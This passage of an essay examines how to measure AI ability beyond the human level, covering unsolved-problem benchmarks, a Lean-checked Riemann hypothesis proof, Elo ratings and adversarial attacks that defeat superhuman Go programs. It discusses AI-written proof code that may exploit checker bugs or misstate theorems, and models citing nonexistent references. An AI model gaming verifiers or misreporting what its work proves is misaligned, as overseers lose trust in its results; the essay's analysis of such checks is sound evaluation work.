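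The essay includes attempts by two models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both acknowledged that they were not superintelligent, and both relied on planted secrets. Gemini asked people to find a "profound" 20-word sentence about AI. Its initials had to spell the beginning of Alan Turing's remark that machines take him by surprise, its Scrabble value had to be 204, and the standard computer codes of its characters had to add up to 14,048. Anybody can set such a puzzle by writing the sentence first and calculating the totals afterwards. Other sentences might fit equally well, and no calculation could show which one was profound. The character-code total was also wrong, because Gemini had counted the initial capital M as lowercase, and the correct total for the printed sentence is 14,016.

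Opus 4.6 wrote five questions. One was a list of ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but the first word, "anchor", broke the rule that the model later gave. Another was how many of the first 200 primes have English names whose letters, numbered from 1 to 26, add up to a prime. A short program could settle this, but the model could not run one and guessed 40 to 50. It concluded that it could not reliably supply the correct answers to its own questions.

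Newer models have come much closer. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a map that uses polynomials to turn one point into another is reversible if a certain quantity calculated from its derivatives is the same everywhere and not zero. A mathematician can check a counterexample with routine algebra, by calculating that quantity and confirming that two different starting points end up in the same place. According to the follow-up post, this result meets the exam's standard. The model cannot have planted the answer, because people had been asking the question for decades.

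Finding the counterexample still does not show that the model is "obviously an ASI", because a system that could only search for unusual polynomials might have found it too. The exam does not require breadth, so passing it shows only that a system is better than people at the exam's questions.

### Unsolved questions as tests

Researchers have also built tests entirely from questions that people had asked but failed to answer. The human baseline on such a test starts at zero, so a machine that solves 3% of the questions has done better on them than everyone who had tried.

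In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people answer one another's questions on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. AI models then removed those that seemed easy, vague or impossible to settle objectively, and people chose the final 500. One of these is how large the volume of a flat-faced solid can be if its edges have a total length of 1.

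There is no answer key, so AI models screen the answers and people check the ones that pass. Nie and colleagues tested this screening on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, hiding the official answers from the models. In the most precise method, two models checked each answer repeatedly, and it passed only if both approved it. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The screen passed 40 answers, of which only 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct ones. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have achieved by rejecting every answer. The screen is useful mainly because it leaves human reviewers with fewer answers to check, of which 40% are correct instead of 13%.

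Nie and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that checking is easier than answering. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a coin toss would judge half the answers correctly, while a random guess at an open-ended question is almost never right.

On 144 of the 500 questions, at least one model gave an answer that passed the screen. People were able to check 91 of these and accepted answers to ten. The rejected answers often cited references that do not exist. The models may have solved more than ten, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions in mid-2026 and had no results for that year's leading models. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate in the screening, at 17.6%,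 but people had verified none of its answers. The older o3 Pro led the ranking with four verified answers. The most likely explanation is that few people had checked GPT-5's answers, in which case the ranking depends on the volunteers' spare time as well as on the models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which is separate from the saturated Tier 4, doesn't need volunteers because it includes only problems whose solutions a computer program can check. One problem asked for a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. There are more than 10^134,000 ways to fill the grid, but checking one takes only 222,778 comparisons between rows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page provisionally lists this problem as solved by AI in August 2026, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude.

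It can be hard to say whether people or an AI solved a problem. That same month, a team solved a well-known problem about the symmetries of equations, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch counted it as a human solution, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. A result with that label shows what a team can do, but how much of the credit belongs to the AI is a matter of judgment.

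Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this set because it removes each problem once it is solved. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. A program can confirm that a grid has the right pattern, but it cannot confirm that no such grid exists, and Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. Even a perfect machine might therefore solve only 60% of them, and nobody would know that this was the highest possible score.

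The checking programs can also be faulty, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs might have missed correct solutions. Other tests accept evidence short of proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some require an exact formula for a number, and the program accepts a formula whose value matches the number to many decimal places. Such a match is strong evidence, but the two values could still differ at later decimal places.

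People also have to decide which problems are worth including. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to settle. Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. After AI solved it, Epoch removed the problem from the set because it judged the problem not notable enough. That judgment may be right, but it is easier to call a problem minor after a machine has solved it.

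Adamczewski and Bloom ask for formal proofs instead, which a computer can check step by step. Bloom, who runs a website about the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, because many that AI had solved earlier were obscure and had straightforward solutions. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) and four other models solved none.

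These scores depend heavily on the budget. In further attempts with more money and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. On one problem it succeeded in two attempts out of four, so a single attempt could easily have given the wrong impression. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page, people and machines had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results that month.

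Fixed sets like this one show how often an AI succeeds. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, points out that announcements of individual discoveries usually leave out how many problems the AI attempted, so nobody can work out its success rate. OpenAI did give a total in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems and full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems attempted, many of which had resisted mathematicians for years.

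### Questions with no cheap check

Adamczewski and Bloom note that even in mathematics, the vast majority of open problems require a general proof rather than an object that a program can test. Easy checks are even rarer outside mathematics. Nie and colleagues had their models discard any question without an objective and verifiable answer, which excludes most questions about policy, strategy, ethics and taste.

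Suppose a machine advises a city to cap rents. An accountant can check the arithmetic and a lawyer can check the statutes it cites. But to find out whether the cap was the better choice, the city would have to go through the same ten years twice, with the cap and without it. A general's plan is no easier to check, because no rule book lists everything the enemy might do. In ethics, people can agree on every fact about a policy and still disagree about how much the living should give up for people born 200 years from now, and no experiment would settle that disagreement.

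The test with the coin and the shuffled graphs works on some of this material. An examiner who sees no difference between two poets could toss a coin to choose one, give a machine an unsigned, unpublished poem by that poet, and ask who wrote it. If the machine answered correctly thirty times in a row, the examiner would have to accept that the poets really differed, but would still not know which was better.

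## Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody yet understands

Mathematicians have gone further than anyone else in accepting answers they cannot follow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the fullest example. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263, while √n is a million.

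Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had not expected a proof until about 2035. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code also proves the same statement for a family of related functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

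Alpöge published no paper, saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. On November 23 he said that the page count was a joke, and that he had aimed for length because he could not produce anything readable anyway. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take about four years to read at 40 pages a day.

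### How a small program can check a long proof

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. One common rule allows a proof to conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". To check a use of this rule, a program finds the two earlier statements and compares the symbols. The meaning of A plays no part in the check, and the procedure is the same however far into the proof the step comes. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but its kernel, the small program that checks each step, works on the same principle. A longer proof takes more time and memory to check, but the kernel stays the same size.

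People therefore have to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, no matter how anyone found the steps in between. A human referee who misread one step in 10,000 would misread about 150 in a proof of 1.5 million steps, whereas a correct kernel would misread none. The Riemann proof contains nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, many of which take numerous steps. The fastest checker got through them in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

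If the kernel does have a fault, however, a very long proof has more opportunities to run into it.

### Buzzard's four questions

A kernel can confirm only that some statement follows from some axioms. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with four questions that people should ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. On November 21, the developers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, answered all four for the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

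Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the one people have in mind. His example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. The faulty version refers to natural numbers instead, and these include 0 in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed even though it is false.

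Alpöge's code uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Number theorists had vetted this definition, which came from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It existed long before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument.

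Other statements are much harder to check. An AI system has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. If one of them contains an error, the proof could be valid but prove a different theorem from the one intended.

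Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day of its release, and dozens of others soon reported the same result.

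Code that compiles may prove something other than what it appears to prove. A programmer could name the statement 1 = 1 "RiemannHypothesis", or change the meaning of a symbol somewhere in 17 million lines. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the statements to be proved and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with Alpöge's theorems and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

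Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson points out that past bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false, although he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof.

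The main protection is to use several kernels written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to contain the same bug. The Riemann proof passed Lean's own kernel and several others, including one written in the programming language Rust. But separately written kernels would still share any flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

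The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result after one day. Maier notes that some of the slowest checks were still running on November 22, but a later version with the same theorems passed six kernels. So people had excellent grounds for accepting the proof before anyone, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. Mathematicians could use the same procedure for a proof far above the human level, as long as they could understand its statement and run the check.

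### When the code and the written argument differ

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had no accompanying paper, so it avoided the common problem of a Lean proof that differs from the written one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an October 2026 paper on this problem by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. An AI translating a written proof into Lean may fill a gap or change the method, so we may learn nothing about the written argument from a successful check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

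A paper's argument can be wrong even when a computer has correctly checked a proof of its theorem. Suppose a paper argues that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even because one of them is always divisible by 4. This argument is wrong, since neither 5 nor 6 is divisible by 4. But the theorem is true, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof that instead used the fact that one of the two numbers is always even. The readable accounts of the Riemann proof that people are now writing with the help of AI could be wrong in the same way.

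OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 added 372 more results to check, in 722 manuscripts. The company's unreleased model had found most of them from a single prompt each. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Only 78 were counterexamples, which are often easy to check by calculation. Most of the rest were general arguments that somebody had to follow or formalise.

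About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. But according to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have been misled.

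OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and 14 other proofs needed repairs. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted. This is encouraging, but three withdrawals over a sign error are too few to show how much safer certified results are.

The written arguments could be as hard to read as the code. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found that most, and perhaps all, of OpenAI's papers were hard for experts to read. One of the most important arguments concerned the Unique Games Conjecture, which states, roughly, that no fast method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Each rule in these puzzles links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value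 of the other.

At least some of this strangeness came from the writing, since the same commentator reported that a colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and received one. The reactions therefore don't by themselves show that the machine reasoned in a way alien to people.

### How much of the proof was Claude's

In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge credits both partners. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting. One method used there, Stepanov's, relies on expressions that equal zero several times over at the same point, as (x − 2)³ does three times at x = 2. Nobody knew what the equivalent should be for whole numbers. Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and guided the work to a suitable setting.

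Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would need about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and acknowledged that he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics.

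The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which is a reason to treat an employee's praise of the company's model with some caution. Alpöge denied that the debut explained the timing. He also gave away credit for what may be the most prized idea in mathematics, which counts in his favour.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, gives Alpöge more of the credit. He argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that the result depended on an exceptional mathematician who guided the system for months, and that current AI could not have produced it alone. The announcement's timeline covers only six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, although Alpöge and Claude had worked together on other problems before that.

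Marcus is right that a joint result does not show what Claude could do by itself, but nobody has shown that Claude could not have reached this one alone. Examiners could give the same model the problem and everything published before October 6, and see how far it got without Alpöge. They could also pair it with other number theorists to see how much his expertise mattered. OpenAI's October results show that a model can solve some long-standing problems from a single prompt, but Marcus could reply that none of those was the Riemann hypothesis.

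He also argues that mathematics gave the system unusual advantages. Hundreds of people had spent years building Mathlib, and a computer could check each step. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but did not carry over to much else. The comparison is a strong objection to calling Claude superintelligent, since the definitions require breadth. It is weaker as a judgment on the mathematics, because chess victories did not leave methods people could use to settle other open questions.

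### Whether people have to understand a proof

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two ideas of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution to a mathematical problem requires both. They compare OpenAI's bare answer about the Navier–Stokes equations to "42", the computer's answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

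Until recently the two kinds usually came together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. People also had to translate their arguments into formal steps by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that this translation took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 an AI system produced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

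Conversely, a readable proof may contain errors if its logic has not been checked. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. By the end of the day, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the draft.

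In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that people can believe a traditional proof without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle go through the argument themselves. The contrast with a computer-checked proof is less sharp than it looks. Most mathematicians take the word of specialists for theorems outside their field. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check of the Riemann proof, and a programmer can read the checker, although repeating the check doesn't show them why the hypothesis is true.

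Their account describes well what mathematicians want, but it would be a poor measure of a machine's ability. If a proof counted only once people understood it, the machines furthest ahead of people would go longest without credit. An examiner can count the Riemann proof as a success for Alpöge and Claude now, and ask separately how much people have learned from it.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao treats understanding as gradual and ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. The first, on an idealised fluid without friction, had a readable proof. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper that was technically readable but needed more work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean, though Tao noted that mathematicians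 could at least ask its human author questions. Aaronson predicted that distilling its ideas would probably take years.

### Deeper insight, more search or poor writing

A proof can be unreadable for at least three reasons. It may depend on an insight that people find hard to grasp. The machine may have searched through far more possibilities than people could and found an argument with no unifying idea. Or it may have written up an ordinary argument badly. These reasons can apply together, but each would lead us to expect something different after the proof is released.

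| Main reason | When people try to shorten the proof | When they try the method elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper insight | A short core remains that experts still struggle to explain | It solves other problems |
| More search | Shortening stops at a long list of unrelated cases | It rarely helps |
| Poor writing | The proof shrinks quickly and experts can soon explain it | It helps as much as the underlying idea allows |

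The proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, is an example of the second kind. In 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Twenty years later another team reduced the number to 633 but still needed a computer to check them.

The Riemann proof shrank far more quickly. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two rewritten versions that prove the same five theorems. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines. The other is meant to be short and has about 76,000, less than half of 1% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed all six kernels the following day.

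This shows that most of the original length had nothing to do with the depth of the argument. Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, reports that Alpöge acknowledged that much of the code was superfluous. But volunteers who tried only deleting unused code cut just 8% or so, and their version never compiled. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument took up 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools it needed, including many established theories that nobody had added to Lean's library. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also 13 million lines long, although number theorists have understood that theorem since the 1990s.

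Something similar had happened in August, when Alpöge used Claude to find a certain structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had sought since 1947. Kakaes's *Transformation* quotes a geometer who called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Another mathematician, Philip Engel, then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument, and did enough of the calculations to be convinced. A person clarified this proof, whereas Claude helped to shorten the Riemann proof. A machine's ability to shorten a proof is weaker evidence that people can understand it than a person's ability to clarify it.

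People can already describe the general route of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2 would push those sums above the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left of the line.

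The hard part is the upper limit. In *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, miho describes one of the central ideas as a conflict between how divisible an object is and how large it can be. For example, the only whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 is 0. The proof applies a much more elaborate version of this idea to the objects that the theta lifts produce.

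Nobody had yet turned this outline into a complete proof that people had read and checked. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but in it the upper limit still depends on 13 statements that it does not prove outright. Two other accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI contributed heavily to both, and no independent reader had fully reviewed either by about the start of December. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis that still lacks a proof of one arithmetic bound.

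So poor writing explains most of the 17 million lines, but it may not explain why the upper limit remains so difficult. That part could contain an insight that people will need years to absorb, or need only a few more weeks of editing. It seems less likely to be a search through unrelated cases, because the method seems to work elsewhere. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its code assumes three published theorems without proving them, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

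Mathematicians could test their understanding by removing a step from the upper-limit argument and asking number theorists who had studied it to restore the step without help from AI. They could also ask them which of several similar statements the same method would prove. If the number theorists did well, the original proof would have been badly written but not beyond human understanding. If they kept failing after years of study while machines used the method to solve new problems, that would be good evidence of an insight that people had not managed to learn.

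## What game-playing programs show about measuring ability above the human range

Chess and Go players have faced clearly superior machines for much longer than number theorists have. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. A child who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate, and the players can count the territory at the end of a game of Go, so an examiner can judge the result without understanding the machine's play. Because the difficulty comes from the opponent, the test gets harder as the players improve.

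### From results to ratings

A single win may be luck, so players' associations estimate ability from many games. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, every player has a number. The difference D between two players' numbers predicts the share of the points that the first will score against the second:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equally rated players should score 50% each. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent should score 76%, and one rated 400 points higher should score 91%. For a rating lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score E is 1/1.01, or about 99%.

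After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 10, a player who leads by 200 points and only draws will lose 10 × (0.76 − 0.5), or 2.6 points. These adjustments correct ratings that predict results badly, without anyone having to judge the moves.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players linked by games, either directly or through common opponents. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating with the international chess federation was 2882, and computer chess lists have put the best engines at roughly 3,600. That difference of about 720 points gives the engine a predicted score of about 98%. But the engines earned their ratings almost entirely against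 other engines, often at different time limits, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Climbing past the best human

A match between very unequal players is a poor measure of the gap between them, just as an easy exam is a poor measure of strong students. Suppose a machine is 1,600 Elo points above the world champion. The Elo formula predicts that the champion would score about one point in 10,000 games. In a 1,600-game match, the machine would have about an 85% chance of winning every game (ignoring draws), and a perfect score sets no upper limit on its ability.

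The same number of games measures the machine's lead far more precisely with three programs between the champion and the machine, each 400 points stronger than the last. The champion plays the first program, the first plays the second, and so on up to the machine, with 400 games in each match. The stronger side should win about 364 games in each match, so the estimate of each gap has a standard error of about 30 points. The four errors combine to about 60, so the machine's estimated lead is 1,600 points, give or take 60.

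Go has a real chain of this kind. According to *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*, Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in 2017, had a rating of 3,670, compared with about 3,500 for Lee Sedol. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 and then lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero.

Three wins prove little by themselves, since a player with only a 37% chance in each game would win all three about 5% of the time. But Master had also won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals. A player with less than a 95% chance in each game would rarely do that, so Master was probably at least 500 points ahead of them. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 score against Master adds about 360 more. On this evidence AlphaGo Zero was at least 860 points above the professionals, although the last 360 points come from games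 between two programs.

A chain of machines could extend the population scales of Romero and colleagues, but somebody would still have to know which answers were correct. Games avoid this problem because their rules determine who wins. Measuring ability this way still assumes that rating differences add up, so that a player who easily beats the player who beat the champion would also easily beat the champion.

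### Where ratings break down

Games cannot measure ability beyond perfect play. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved draughts (checkers) in 2007. The game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If a perfect player draws 98 games out of 100 against a nearly perfect one and wins the other two, its score of 51% gives it a rating lead of only 7 points. A machine a thousand times more capable could not play better than the perfect player, so draughts could not reveal the difference. Chess is not solved, but frequent draws between strong engines also narrow the gaps between their ratings.

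Ratings also fail when results form a cycle. If A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90% and C beats A in 90%, the best-fitting ratings are equal, so they predict 50% for every pairing and are wrong by 40 percentage points.

The most serious limit of measuring ability through contests is that few activities outside games have fixed rules and a winner. Two history teachers cannot compete head to head at teaching. Rival companies do compete, but one may win because it began with more money. In a negotiation, the side that wins the most concessions may have ruined an agreement that would have served both.

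### Rating general models

Kaggle Game Arena applies the contest method to general AI models. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, launched it with chess in August 2025. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players argue over whom to eliminate.

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models plays 40 games of chess, taking each colour equally often. The models receive the position as text, without a list of legal moves, and lose if they offer four illegal moves in a row. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries in a game, so a low rating partly reflects losing track of the pieces. In poker, where luck matters more, each pair plays 20,000 hands. They play every deal twice, swapping seats and cards, so that both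 get the same luck.

The models ranked very differently in the two games. Gemini 3 Pro led the chess list with 1325 points but came eighth of ten in poker, where it lost money. GPT-5.2 was fourth in chess and first in poker. Even within poker, GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

The figure of 1325 is measured from the weakest model, which the organisers set to zero, so it is not a human rating. They could estimate the models' place on an established scale only by having them play weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said at the launch that specialised engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". The best general model in such a list could therefore be far weaker than the best machine, and weaker than many people.

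Plomecka and colleagues report that by November 2026 the arena had grown to ten games and 39 models. They combined 147,015 contests into one rating, giving each game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. To save money, they concentrated on matches between models with similar ratings. Models within 40 points of each other played about 96% of the permitted games, while those at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

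A single rating hides differences that would matter to anyone choosing a model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at one point rated only four points apart, but Opus 5 had won their matches in every board game except chess, and Sol had won at poker by 118 to 82. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one underlying strength that carries across games. The pool also contains no people, so the ratings cannot show which models, if any, are above the human range. Adding strong human players in all ten games would help, although it would show that a model is better than people only at those games.

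### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The results form a cycle: the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the attacker, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recounts. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

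By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97% score implies that it is about 600 points stronger than KataGo. That would put the attacker far above every human champion, which is clearly wrong, since amateurs beat it. KataGo had shown its strength in ordinary games, where opponents do not try to make it build rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs.

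For the first defence, KataGo's developer changed its training in December 2022 so that a small share of its practice games started from positions that showed the trick. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, its success rate rose to 92%. They also found an unrelated weakness, which a different attacker used to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman.

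For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. Searching more positions helped the defender, but even at 65,536 a move, the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games.

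The third repair replaced the type of neural network, in case the design had caused the blind spot. The new program reached professional level but also lost to the ring. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself rarely faces strategies it would not play.

KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to its training data in February 2024. The resulting May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to an attacker using another variant of the ring, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Nobody appears to have published a fix since then that withstands newly trained attackers.

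Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on who chooses the positions. It beats any champion who plays normally, so it is superhuman by the usual standard of average results. It fails a second standard, proposed by Tseng and colleagues, that nobody should be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. The first standard is enough for someone who wants advice on ordinary games, but someone who has to face a determined opponent needs the second.

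The attacks also show a limit of testing by contest. Years of victories over strong players had not revealed the ring weakness, and more victories probably would not have revealed it either. The researchers found it by using a machine to search for failures, and that machine did not have to be good at Go. Examiners might be able to find a superintelligence's weak points in the same way, but only if they could run it as often as they liked. They would also have to be able to recognise its failures, which is easy in Go because the final score shows who won.

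### Checking answers against one another

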